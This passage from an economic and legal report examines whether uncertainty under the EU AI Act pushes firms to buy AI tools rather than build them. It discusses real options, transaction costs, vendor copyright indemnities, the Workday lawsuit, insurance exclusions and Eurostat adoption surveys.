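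These comparisons assume that the tool is worth more to the company than any of the options costs. If it is worth only 135, buying loses 5, building with full compliance loses 45, and building without compliance is too risky at even odds, so the company goes without the tool. If the company had known that the rule didn't apply, it would have built the tool and gained 35.

### Waiting for an answer

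A company that neither builds nor buys now can still do either later. *Investment under Uncertainty*, a textbook by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, centers on the value of keeping that choice open. If a firm can't recover the money it invests but can delay the decision, investing today gives up a valuable option to wait.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today. Waiting is worth more because the firm avoids building a factory if the price falls. If the factory costs less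 than $642, building now is worth more, because the lost year of sales outweighs the risk of a price drop.

Pindyck lists uncertainty about future regulation as one thing that might hold back investment, though he calls the gap between theory and evidence "disturbing". The theory fits American electricity generation, where firms invested less between 1996 and 2000 in states where it was less certain whether market restructuring would become law. But a power plant is about as irreversible as any investment, much more so than a CV tool.

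In the worked example, a company at even odds gains little by waiting. It pays 140 if it buys today, and either 100 or 140, so 120 on average, if it waits for a definite answer. Saving 20 on average justifies the delay only if the company would lose less than that by going a year without the tool. It would lose more if the tool saves recruiters much time. If the tool is worth only 135, though, waiting is better than giving up, because the company has a 50 percent chance of gaining 35 later.

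Europe's postponement of the high-risk duties changes the calculation, because official guidelines may now clarify which systems are covered before those duties begin. If they do, a company can build now and do the compliance work only if its system is covered. Building then costs 100 plus 80 times the chance of coverage, and buying costs 130 plus 10 times that chance. Building is cheaper as long as the chance is below about 43 percent, compared with 10 percent in the earlier calculation. The exemption for systems already in use might save the builder the 80 entirely. So a clear date with clear guidance before it removes much of the pressure to buy, at least for companies that can add the paperwork and testing afterwards at the same price.

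Companies that have already bought may not switch back. Suppose the price of 130 covers three years, at about 43 a year, and the company learns after one year that the rule doesn't apply. Two more years of the vendor's tool cost 87, while building a replacement for those years costs 100, so the company stays with the vendor. A few years of doubt could therefore have a lasting effect on who supplies AI, even if regulators later clarify what the rule covers.

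### Why doubt can also favour building

A separate economic theory explains when firms make things themselves, and uncertainty plays a different role in it. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms produce things they could buy because using the market has costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing and enforcing a contract. Williamson (2009) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, when those costs become serious. Buying works well for generic goods because a dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere. In-house production becomes the better choice when buyer and supplier have each made investments that are useful only to the other, and large, unforeseen disturbances then upset the contract.

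A change in the law, or in how regulators read it, is such a disturbance. Suppose the company has spent two years fitting its work around one vendor's tool, and a regulator then rules that the summaries are high-risk, so the tool has to be redesigned. The vendor can raise its price, delay, or drop the feature, and the company cannot easily leave. If the company had built the tool, it could have decided what to change. On this reasoning, legal doubt is a reason to buy a generic assistant for writing letters but to build a tool that depends on the company's own files and methods.

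Williamson also warns that a cost, however large, affects the choice only if it differs between building and buying. Vague law burdens both builders and buyers. In the worked example, doubt about coverage pushes firms towards vendors only because the builder has 80 at stake and the buyer has 10.

Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, expects AI coding agents to make building more attractive for simple internal tools and for software that sets a firm apart. He expects firms to keep buying regulated software, such as personnel systems in regulated industries, because established vendors already have the certificates and audit trails. His framework is conceptual, and he has not tested it. It also combines duties and uncertainty about those duties in a single measure, "compliance exposure", so the two can't be separated.

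Many investors expected a bigger shift to building, and an index of American software companies fell about 25 percent in the first quarter of 2026 on fears that customers would write their own programs. In the worked example, even a covered firm builds once building costs less than 60. But Klotz cites the common estimate that running and maintaining software makes up 60 to 80 percent of its lifetime cost. If the figure is 70 percent, free development would cut the cost of building from 100 to 70, still above 60, so the covered firm would still buy. Agents would also have to cut maintenance costs, which Klotz thinks they do only in part.

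### One legal analysis, many customers

A definite legal answer is worth 20 to the company at even odds of coverage, because it lowers the company's average cost from 140 to 120. Its value peaks at 36, when the chance of coverage is 10 percent. A legal opinion that costs 50 is therefore never worth buying for a single company with these costs, so the company stays uncertain even though a lawyer could resolve the question.

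For a vendor, the same legal opinion costs little per customer. If 200 customers use one product in the same way, the legal question is the same for all of them, and an opinion that costs 50 comes to 0.25 each. Vendors already spread their compliance costs this way, and uncertainty about coverage adds the cost of finding out which rules apply.

Customers can share the cost of a vendor's analysis only while they use the product in the same way. A customer that retrains the product or applies it to a task the vendor never analysed needs a new analysis and must pay for it alone.

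Builders can share some of the work too. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) interprets the Act to mean that a firm adapting someone else's model documents only the layers it controls, such as its own training data and the documents the system searches, and mostly relies on the original provider's paperwork for the underlying model. Official guidance also gives firms a shared analysis at almost no cost. As the Commission's examples settle more cases, a vendor's legal department becomes less valuable to its customers.

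### Other ways to respond

In practice, firms have more options than the example gave them, and most of these options don't bring new business to an AI vendor.

| Response to doubt | What the firm gives up | Who supplies the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Build and comply in full | Money, perhaps for duties it doesn't have | The firm |
| Build and ignore the rule | Safety from penalties | The firm |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Possibly some quality | The firm, on a free model |
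| Narrow the tool until it falls outside the rule | Some of its usefulness | The firm or a vendor |
| Replace AI with simpler software | Whatever only AI can do | A maker of ordinary software, or the firm |
| Buy a product and leave it unmodified | A close fit with its own work | The vendor |
| Wait, or drop the project | The benefits, for a time or for good | Nobody |

Firms that fear becoming a provider by accident may prefer to leave a vendor's product unmodified. For example, if retraining a vendor's hiring tool on a company's past hires would add 25 to the tool's value but might raise the cost of the company's legal duties from 10 to 80, the company will probably leave the tool alone. The company was already the vendor's customer, so the vendor's market share stays the same. But the company's engineers or a local consultant lose the work of adapting the tool, and every customer ends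 up with the same one.

Simpler software can be the cheapest way to avoid this uncertainty. A filter that applies a manager's written rules isn't an AI system under the Act, so the company doesn't have to work out whether its use is high-risk. If the filter costs 40 and is worth 75 to the company, it is a better choice than an AI tool worth 135 that the company can't profitably buy. Applicants don't necessarily benefit, since a crude keyword filter can reject good people without anyone having documented or tested it.

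Adapting an open-weight model makes building cheaper, which gives firms less reason to buy. But lawyers disagree about which changes make a firm the provider of a new model. The Commission's test is based on computing power. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg based on the kind of change instead. They treat custom instructions and light retraining as insubstantial, but retraining on human feedback as substantial, even though it may use little computing power. A company could be a thousand times below the Commission's threshold and still count as the provider of a new model under their proposal. For now, the Commission's test is the one that applies in practice.

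### When buying doesn't mean buying from the largest

Spreading a fixed cost over more customers saves a lot per customer at first and then almost nothing. Suppose a vendor spends 500 on legal work and compliance for a hiring tool. With 10 customers, that is 50 each, which is hard to recover on a price of 130. With 200 customers it is 2.5 each, and with 50,000 it is 0.01. A technology giant's cost advantage over the vendor with 200 customers is therefore less than 2 percent of the price, which a slightly better product would outweigh. Compliance work puts the smallest vendors at a disadvantage, but it gives buyers little reason to prefer a giant to a mid-sized specialist.

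Legal doubt can even favour specialist vendors. A company that sells only hiring software can hardly deny that its product is for hiring, so it takes on the provider's duties and includes their cost in its price. The vendor of a general assistant has good reason to exclude hiring from its terms and marketing. A customer that uses the assistant to rank CVs anyway may then become the provider and bear the full 80 cost of those duties, which brings its total to 210. The specialist could charge up to 70 more than the assistant and still be cheaper.

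A vendor's size matters more if the buyer is worried about what happens when something goes wrong. A small vendor may have excellent documentation but be unable to pay a customer's losses, or may have gone out of business by the time a regulator investigates. This gives the buyer a reason to choose a large company, provided it has promised to pay.

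## What do vendors' indemnities cover?

The indemnities that large AI vendors publish cover only lawsuits over intellectual property, chiefly copyright. They don't cover fines under the AI Act or compensation for a rejected applicant who proves discrimination. So they give very little protection to a firm that buys from a large vendor because it can't tell whether an AI rule applies to it, though the purchase may help the firm in other ways.

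### How an indemnity works

Suppose the recruitment company uses an AI assistant to write a job advertisement, and a publisher sues because two paragraphs match an article it owns. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a fairly typical indemnity, and under it the case would go roughly like this:

1. The publisher's claim is the trigger. It comes from a third party, and it alleges that the company's paid use of the service, or the output, violates intellectual property rights. Costs that the company runs up on its own, such as reprinting the advertisement, trigger nothing.
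2. The company has to notify Anthropic promptly and cooperate. If it doesn't, and this materially harms the defence, Anthropic no longer has to help.
3. Some facts exclude the claim. If a recruiter pasted the article into the prompt, for example, the claim arises from the company's own input and Anthropic owes nothing.
4. Otherwise Anthropic takes over the defence. It chooses the lawyers and the strategy, and it negotiates any settlement.
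5. If the publisher wins, Anthropic pays the judgment. It also pays a settlement that it has approved.

An indemnity's cover for legal defence can be worth more than its cover for damages. In an invented example, fighting a publisher's claim costs €150,000, and the publisher has a one-in-ten chance of winning €100,000. The expected damages are €10,000, so nearly all of the indemnity's value comes from covering the legal fees.

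In exchange, the company gives up control of the case. Anthropic might want to fight for years to win a useful precedent, while the company would prefer to pay the publisher and move on. The company can reject a settlement that makes it admit wrongdoing or take on continuing duties, but it can't force Anthropic to settle.

Anthropic limits most of its liability to the fees that the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but it exempts the indemnity from that limit. OpenAI did the same in its services agreement of May 2025. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), an entry in a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows the same exemption in the version dated January 2026. A vendor could therefore pay a judgment of several million euros on behalf of a customer that pays €20,000 a year, but the customer could recover at most €20,000 for most other failures.

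Under its agreement, OpenAI can also act when a lawsuit looks likely but hasn't been filed. It can buy the necessary rights or change the service. If neither is practicable, it can end the contract, which leaves the customer without the software, and refund any prepaid amount the customer hasn't used.

### Four vendors compared

Microsoft promises to defend customers against claims over output from its Copilot assistants and from eligible OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. OpenAI makes a similar promise in its *Service terms* (2026) for ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, and for its API, through which other firms' software calls its models. It excludes ChatGPT Business, its plan for smaller teams, which a 60-person company might well choose. Google Cloud makes separate promises about output and about the data Google used to train its models. Anthropic covers both in a single clause.

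The conditions differ more than the promises do. This is how they stood between July and November 2026:

| What the customer does | Microsoft | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the output | Cover, unless the customer should know that the result is likely to infringe | No cover | No cover | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the edit |
| Combines the output with other firms' products | None of the five conditions forbids it | No cover | Output must come from Google's own models | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the combination |
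| Turns off safety filters | No cover | No cover | No cover | No specific rule, but breaking the terms can end cover |
| Retrains the model on its own data | Cover, if it had rights to the data | Cover, if it had rights to the data | Cover, if it had rights to the data | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from its data |

The rule on editing probably matters most in practice, since few people publish a model's draft unedited. Read literally, Google's and OpenAI's terms don't cover edited output, even if the customer left the copied paragraphs unchanged. A court might read the wording more generously, or the vendor might not insist on it, but a customer can't count on either. Anthropic's wording is safer for the customer, because an edit removes coverage only if the claim arises from that edit.

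The rule on combinations affects the choice between building and buying. A company that builds a summariser on OpenAI's API feeds the output into software that OpenAI didn't supply, as API customers normally do. OpenAI presumably doesn't mean to exclude every API customer, since that would make its promise to them meaningless, but the wording leaves room for argument. A company that uses a finished assistant as it comes has less to worry about, so these terms give customers a mild reason to use products unmodified.

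All four vendors exclude trademark claims over output that the customer uses in trade. If the recruitment company's AI-designed logo resembles a competitor's, the indemnity won't cover a trademark claim. Anthropic also excludes patented inventions that appear in an output, which matters more to engineers than to recruiters.

Microsoft requires the most paperwork. Its Copilot assistants have fixed safety systems, so customers have nothing to configure. But a firm that builds its own product on Azure, and can adjust those systems, has to follow Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. The firm must give the model a standing instruction to avoid copyright infringement. It must also test its product for reproduced third-party content, fix any significant problem and keep the report for Microsoft to see if a claim arises. For open-ended writing, two filters must be on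 and set to block, one for known protected text and the other for attempts to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions.

It isn't obvious whether a CV summariser counts as open-ended writing, so a customer can be as unsure what the indemnity covers as what the law covers. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by a licensing adviser, notes that Microsoft lists the requirements on a separate page and can change them without amending the contract. Microsoft generally gives existing customers six months to comply with changes. It also revises the main terms often, and its *Summary of Changes* (2026) records another clarification of its AI rules on 15 November.

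Some products have no indemnity. OpenAI excludes anything in beta and a tool that creates synthetic voices from text prompts. Google Cloud publishes a list of covered services, which includes the generally available versions of Gemini and of its image and video models. Its catalogue offers more than 200 models, but the indemnity doesn't cover the many that come from other companies or any that Google has released openly.

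### Why the promises are about copyright

Several AI vendors offered customers copyright indemnities within a few months of each other in 2023. According to the law firm Proskauer, Microsoft announced its commitment for Copilot on 7 September, IBM followed on 28 September and Google in October. OpenAI was next, and Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes an offer from Anthropic near the end of the year. Adobe and Shutterstock had made promises too. Microsoft told paying customers that they could use Copilot "without worrying about copyright claims". Customers of free versions generally got nothing. The EU didn't publish the AI Act until the following year, so doubt about its coverage can hardly have prompted these offers.

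Copyright risk alone was enough to frighten customers. An American court can award up to $30,000 for each infringed work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof that the copyright owner lost anything. Not knowing that the use was infringing can reduce the damages but isn't a defence. A customer that publishes AI output has no practical way to check it against all of the model's training data.

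American courts have since answered part of the question about training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, largely because the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a rival's case summaries to train a legal search tool. The judges distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't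 settle whether training generative AI is fair use.

Courts have said much less about outputs, where customers are most exposed. The writers who sued Anthropic didn't allege that its model reproduced their books for users. News publishers did make that kind of allegation against OpenAI and Microsoft, and their case was still pending in November 2026. For now, nobody can put a reliable price on the risk that the indemnities cover. If the courts eventually side with the developers on both questions, the indemnities will cost vendors little and have little value for customers.

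### What happens when an AI rule applies

Suppose a regulator decides that the company's CV summariser is a high-risk system and that the company has skipped the required documentation. None of the four indemnities would help, because the regulator isn't alleging intellectual property infringement. Anthropic also excludes allegations that arise from the customer's own violations of law.

The vendors openly leave this risk with the customer. Microsoft makes customers responsible for the legal and regulatory compliance of any application or agent they create. Google Cloud warns that its generative services "are not designed for or intended to meet" the customer's regulatory obligations. Microsoft's terms have a "High-Risk Use" section, but it covers software whose failure could kill or injure someone or damage property or the environment, which is a different category from the AI Act's. A CV-ranking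 tool, for example, is high-risk under the Act but not under Microsoft's terms. Customers who fall within Microsoft's category have to indemnify Microsoft.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement similarly requires the customer to pay OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim related to the customer's own application. If a rejected applicant sued both the recruitment company and OpenAI over a summariser the company had built, the company could have to pay two sets of legal bills. This duty adds to the builder's risk, and a company that adapts an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't owe it to OpenAI.

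A vendor could write a broader promise, and some large customers may negotiate one. But a contract can't change whom the regulator fines under the AI Act. At most, it can let the fined firm claim the money back from someone else, and courts don't always allow this. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), England's Court of Appeal refused to let a supermarket company recover a competition fine from the directors and employees it blamed, reasoning that the law had imposed the penalty on the company itself. A firm that could pass on every fine would also have less reason to obey the rules. Other countries may treat the question differently, and a judge might have more sympathy for a firm whose only mistake was to trust its vendor.

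A vendor's promise that the tool complies with the law avoids some of this difficulty. If the tool does not comply, the customer can claim damages for breach of contract, including the cost of replacing it, up to the cap. In the build-or-buy arithmetic, a year of the vendor's tool cost about €43,000 and the loss from breaking the rule was €4 million, so a cap of one year's fees would cover about 1 percent of that loss.

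A buyer's protection comes mostly from the Act, which puts the heavier duties on the vendor whether or not the vendor offers an indemnity.

### What other AI vendors promise

The four large vendors are not typical. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an analysis for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, drew on data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. She compared AI vendors' contracts with ordinary contracts for online software:

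| Term | AI vendors | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnifies customers against third parties' intellectual property claims | 33% | not given |
| Commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Caps the vendor's own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |

On these figures, a customer is less than half as likely to get a general promise of legal compliance from an AI vendor as from an ordinary software company. The difference in liability caps is small, and Mack describes it as close to the norm. The 17 percent figure may overstate the protection customers get, because a vendor that commits to obeying the laws that apply to it hasn't promised that the customer's use is legal. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, Anthropic undertakes to comply with the laws that apply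 to it as supplier, and the customer with those that apply to it as user.

The sample is hard to judge because Mack doesn't say how many AI vendors it contains or how TermScout chose them. The analysis is undated, and she had only limited, anonymised access to the data. If the sample held 30 AI vendors, 17 percent would be five contracts, and two more would raise that to 23 percent. Companies that submit contracts for certification may also differ from those that don't.

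Another problem with applying the 33 percent to the concentration argument is that it counts vendors rather than customers, so a start-up with ten clients weighs as much as Microsoft. Since all four of the large vendors above offer an indemnity, the share of business spending that comes with one is almost certainly higher than a third. That is consistent with the idea that indemnities favour large firms, but it would also be true if customers had chosen those firms for other reasons.

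Vendors that indemnify customers may exclude infringement by the AI's output, which is the part that matters for generative AI. IPsoft, a maker of business assistants, excluded such claims from the indemnity in its December 2024 AI terms. A customer skimming those terms would find an intellectual property indemnity and might not notice that it covered only the software itself.

### When the vendor becomes a defendant

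An American case may change who pays when hiring software discriminates. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in federal court in California in 2023, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools for screening applicants discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday sells the software, and its customers do the hiring. The company argued that it was a neutral supplier and that employment laws didn't apply to it.

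In July 2024 the court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but let the claim that it acted as its customers' "agent" proceed, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). The court reasoned that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. In June 2026, ruling on another motion to dismiss, the court let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software might rely on indirect signs such as gaps in employment, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. That wasn't a ruling on the merits, as Duane Morris stresses, so no court had yet found that the tools discriminate.

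In the United States, a judge is working out which firm in the supply chain carries the duties, years after employers bought the software. The AI Act settles this in advance by defining the provider.

The lawsuit against Workday should give little comfort to employers that use its tools. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court approved notice to a group of applicants that could number in the millions, and ordered Workday to hand over its customer list. The law firm expects disputes over indemnities and possible claims against the employers themselves. An employer that bought its screening tool may therefore be drawn into litigation that an employer with a small in-house tool would have avoided, because the vendor was large enough to attract a class action.

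Vendors' liability could still make buying more attractive. If Workday is liable for its tools, it has a stronger reason to test them, but it might also raise its prices or require customers to indemnify it. The effect on small makers of hiring software is easier to predict, because one such suit could put most of them out of business.

### Insurers pull back

A firm without a vendor's indemnity can try to buy insurance instead, but that is getting harder. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest one for general liability policies removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a wider exclusion, for any use of AI, in policies that protect directors and professional firms.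 The effect of such wording depends on how many insurers attach it to their policies.

These exclusions make a large vendor's indemnity worth more in one fairly narrow area. General liability policies have usually covered copyright claims only when the infringement is in the policyholder's own advertising, such as an AI-written brochure for the recruitment company's services. If the insurer adds the exclusion, the vendor's indemnity may be the company's only remaining protection against a copyright claim over the brochure, so the company has more reason to write it with Copilot than with an open-weight model.

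The exclusions change very little for the CV summariser, because standard general liability policies don't normally pay regulatory fines, and they leave applicants' discrimination claims to employment practices policies. An indemnity limited to intellectual property doesn't cover those fines or claims either.

The exclusions may matter more for vendors. A small software company relies on its insurer to back the promises it makes to customers, while a technology giant can pay from its own funds. If insurers exclude AI from professional liability policies, small vendors will find it harder to match a large one's indemnity. But Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling liability cover for AI failures in 2025 with backing from underwriters at Lloyd's of London. If such policies become cheap and common, small vendors could use them to make their indemnities more credible.

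### Does the promise have to come from a giant?

An uncapped indemnity from a company with €5 million is in practice worth at most €5 million. If one customer publishes a copied article and the bill comes to €250,000, a mid-sized vendor can pay it. But if a court decided that a popular model infringed copyright in almost everything it produced, a thousand customers could claim at once, and at €250,000 each the bill would be €250 million, which only a large company could pay. Even then, customers are unlikely to be the main targets. Rights holders have so far mostly sued the developers, because the developers have the money and did the copying.

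A vendor's willingness to offer an indemnity depends on its training data as well as its size. Shutterstock, a stock-image seller far smaller than Google, was among the early companies to offer one. It could do so because it had licences for the pictures used to train its image generator. A specialist that knows exactly what went into its model takes less risk in giving an indemnity than a large company that trained on much of the web.

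SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms January 2026* (2026) compares the indemnity terms of companies whose models Microsoft sells on its cloud. Mistral, a French developer much smaller than Meta, indemnifies customers against claims that its models infringe patents, copyrights, trademarks or trade secrets. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, requires customers to indemnify it, and so does Black Forest Labs, a small German maker of image models. Size doesn't explain which of these companies protect their customers.

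Anthropic promises to defend its customer and the customer's personnel, successors and assigns. If the recruitment company buys a start-up's summariser that runs on Anthropic's model, only the start-up is Anthropic's customer, so the start-up has to make its own promise to the recruitment company. If a publisher then sues the recruitment company, it is unclear whether the start-up could recover from Anthropic what it pays out. Buying directly from the laboratory avoids this problem, which gives large vendors an advantage over the small firms that build on their models.

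Open-weight models usually come without an indemnity, so if one reproduces someone's article, the company running it pays its own legal costs. A summary of a CV takes its words from the CV, so it is unlikely to reproduce a passage from a novel or a newspaper. Marketing copy, illustrations and program code are much more exposed to copyright claims. The lack of an indemnity is therefore a reason for an advertising agency to avoid open-weight models, but hardly one for a recruiter who wants summaries, even though the recruiter is the one who faces heavy duties under the AI Act.

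### Do indemnities change what firms buy?

Neither the contracts nor Mack's figures show whether an indemnity has ever changed a purchase. It plausibly has in some cases, since a company's lawyers can veto a product that lacks one. Indemnities could help explain why a customer picks one of the four vendors over a smaller firm or an open-weight model, but the four vendors' promises are so alike that they explain little about the choice among them.

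Microsoft promised indemnity more than three months before Anthropic did in 2023, so a researcher with purchase records might be able to test whether business customers favoured Microsoft during the gap, especially for work with images and code, where copyright worries are greatest. Three months is a short time in corporate purchasing, though, and Microsoft was also releasing new Copilot products then. OpenAI's output promise names ChatGPT Enterprise but not ChatGPT Business, which allows another comparison. Those plans also differ in price and features, so a researcher would want to look at cases where the terms changed but the products didn't.

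Even a clear result would be evidence about copyright risk rather than uncertainty about AI rules. Even if the AI Act didn't exist, a firm that fears a publisher's lawsuit would have the same reason to prefer an indemnified model, so clarifying what the Act covers would not change its preference.

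## How do firms obtain AI now, and how much does legal doubt explain?

Most firms that use AI buy it, and European firms were already buying it before the EU had an AI law. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, ran a detailed survey in early 2021, before the Commission proposed the AI Act that April. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024), 53 percent of the firms using AI had bought ready-to-use commercial software. Outside suppliers had developed or modified systems for 38 percent. Staff had written software or modified a commercial product at 28 percent and modified open-source software at 22 percent. The figures total more than 100 percent because many firms obtained AI in several ways.

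Large firms tailored AI more often than small ones. Outside suppliers had developed or modified AI for 53 percent of the large firms that used it, compared with 34 percent of the small ones. Staff had modified commercial products at 39 percent of large users and 25 percent of small users. Information and communication was the only sector where most firms built their own AI, at 55 percent. So in 2021 the typical builder was a software company, and a recruitment company with 60 staff that built its own AI would have been unusual.

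An earlier EU survey, which the polling company Ipsos summarised in *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence*, found a similar pattern in 2020. The most common approach was to buy ready-made AI, which 59 percent of firms had done, while 20 percent had developed AI fully in-house.

These figures are out of date. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, from data.europa.eu, shows that the share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025, so most of today's users started later, when a firm could subscribe to a general assistant in an afternoon. Ready-made products probably make up a larger share now. An undated table from Spain's statistics office, INE, is consistent with this. It lists 43 percent of firms, apparently as a share of AI users, as buyers of ready-to-use systems and only 7 percent as having systems their own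 employees developed.

The clearest recent shift from building AI to buying it comes from the United States. Menlo Ventures, the venture capital firm whose market share figures appeared earlier, found in its year-end survey for 2025 that businesses bought 76 percent of their AI applications and built the rest, compared with a split of 53 to 47 a year before. The argument about concentration predicts this shift, but most American firms have little reason to worry about the AI Act, and Colorado's law had not yet taken effect. The simplest explanation is that there were few good products to buy in 2024 and many by the end of 2025.

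### How many firms are near a legal boundary?

In 2021, 8 percent of EU firms that used AI applied it to recruitment or personnel management. These were about 0.6 percent of all EU firms, so legal doubt about hiring tools could hardly have affected the AI market then.

More firms are exposed today. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) describes a Eurobarometer poll in which 42 percent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies said they used AI or "algorithmic management", software that helps managers organise work or judge performance. Of those users, 36 percent used it to monitor performance and productivity, which is about 15 percent of all the companies surveyed. The AI Act lists monitoring and evaluating workers as a high-risk use. The 15 percent overstates the exposure, since some of this software involves no AI and some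 tracks the output of a warehouse rather than of a person. Still, it suggests that many ordinary firms now use software whose classification could be in question, whether or not they realise it.

### Legal doubt among firms without AI

Eurostat also asks why firms don't use AI. In a small group of firms, about 54 percent cite unclear legal consequences as a reason, a figure that politicians and lobbyists like to quote.

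In 2025, about 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, 11 percent had considered it but didn't use it, and 69 percent had never considered it. Eurostat's 54 percent is a share of the firms that considered AI but didn't use it, as the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, explains in *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. That is about 6 percent of all firms.

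| Reason for not using AI, 2025 | Firms that considered AI and don't use it | All firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 5.9% |
| Concern about data protection and privacy | 52.7% | 5.8% |
| Cost too high | 38.4% | 4.2% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 17.8% | 2.0% |

Markeviciute reports in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* that 7.5 percent of firms with 50 to 249 employees considered AI but held back and cite legal doubt as a reason, compared with 8.1 percent of larger firms. The share is higher among larger firms mainly because more of them have considered AI. Among firms that considered it and held back, roughly half cite legal doubt in both size classes, so on this measure legal doubt is about as common in companies with legal departments as in those without.

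Firms could give several reasons, and the shares for the five in the table add up to 233 percent, so the average firm gave more than two. Many of the 6 percent, then, had legal doubts and also lacked staff who could make the technology work, so legal advice alone would not have been enough for them.

The question also covers much more than the AI Act. A firm might tick the same box because it fears a copyright claim, doesn't know who pays when a chatbot misleads a customer, or can't tell whether it may feed customer records into a model. The timing of the surveys suggests that these general worries are the main reason firms tick it. Eurostat usually runs its surveys in the first months of the year, so the 2024 round came before the EU published the Act and the 2025 round came after. The share citing unclear legal consequences rose only from 52.5 to 53.6 percent. If doubt about the Act's coverage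 were the main reason, the share should have changed more than that after publication.

Doubt did not keep firms in general away from AI either. Adoption in the EU more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the Act was new and the Commission's guidance was missing, although part of the rise came from Eurostat adding an eighth technology to its definition in 2025. In Finland, 55 percent of firms used AI in spring 2026, up 17 points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). In Latvia the share was 18.5 percent, the national statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, reported the same month. The AI Act is the same in both countries, so the wording of Annex III can't explain why Finnish firms are three times as likely to use AI as Latvian ones.

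For the argument about concentration, though, the biggest problem with the Eurostat question about barriers is that it went only to firms that don't use AI. A firm that wanted to build a CV summariser but bought one from Microsoft because it was worried about the law counts as an AI user, so it was never asked. The 6 percent are firms that did not adopt AI, and so are potential customers that vendors didn't get. If legal doubt alone had stopped all of them, which is surely an exaggeration, and they would otherwise have adopted AI, the number of firms using AI would have been about 30 percent higher without it. On the 2021 pattern, more than half of the newcomers would have bought something ready-made. The best official figures on legal doubt therefore show an effect that reduces vendors' sales, but they can't show whether legal doubt also increases them.

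Lack of expertise may better explain why firms buy AI. It is the most common barrier and varies little with firm size. AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026), which summarises Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026), puts it at 70.9 percent for small firms and 65.1 percent for large ones. A company with nobody who can adapt a model will buy a finished product whether the law is clear or vague. Any study of whether legal doubt leads firms to buy has to control for technical expertise, because a firm without engineers is also likely to lack a specialist in AI law.

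### What do the surveys about the AI Act add?

Business groups have asked firms about regulation more directly. The survey in which 58 percent of developers reported delays came out in October 2025, not February 2026 as TechRound reports. ACT, The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, commissioned it from the polling firm TechnoMetrica, which questioned more than 1,000 small firms in the EU, the UK and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of ACT's funding came from Apple, which has its own dispute with EU regulators. ACT doesn't say in its summary how many respondents were European developers.

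The American half of the survey is the most useful part because it gives a comparison for the European figure. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* noted that 44 percent of small developers in the United States also blamed regulation for delays. The 14-point difference includes any effects of the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for the largest platforms) and every other difference between the two places, as well as the AI Act.

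ACT's estimate of what the delays cost is not usable. TechRound attributed the losses to legal uncertainty, but nobody measured the losses, and the calculation doesn't include uncertainty. Most of the total is savings that firms supposedly missed because AI models reached them late. ACT multiplies a median firm's operating expenses of $1.75 million by four fractions: the share of firms that save money with AI (85 percent), the share that face delays (60 percent), the share of savings that depend on the delayed models (assumed to be 50 percent), and the share that firms can't recover through workarounds (assumed to be 70 percent). ACT therefore puts the cost of a year's delay at about 18 percent of operating expenses, or $313,000.

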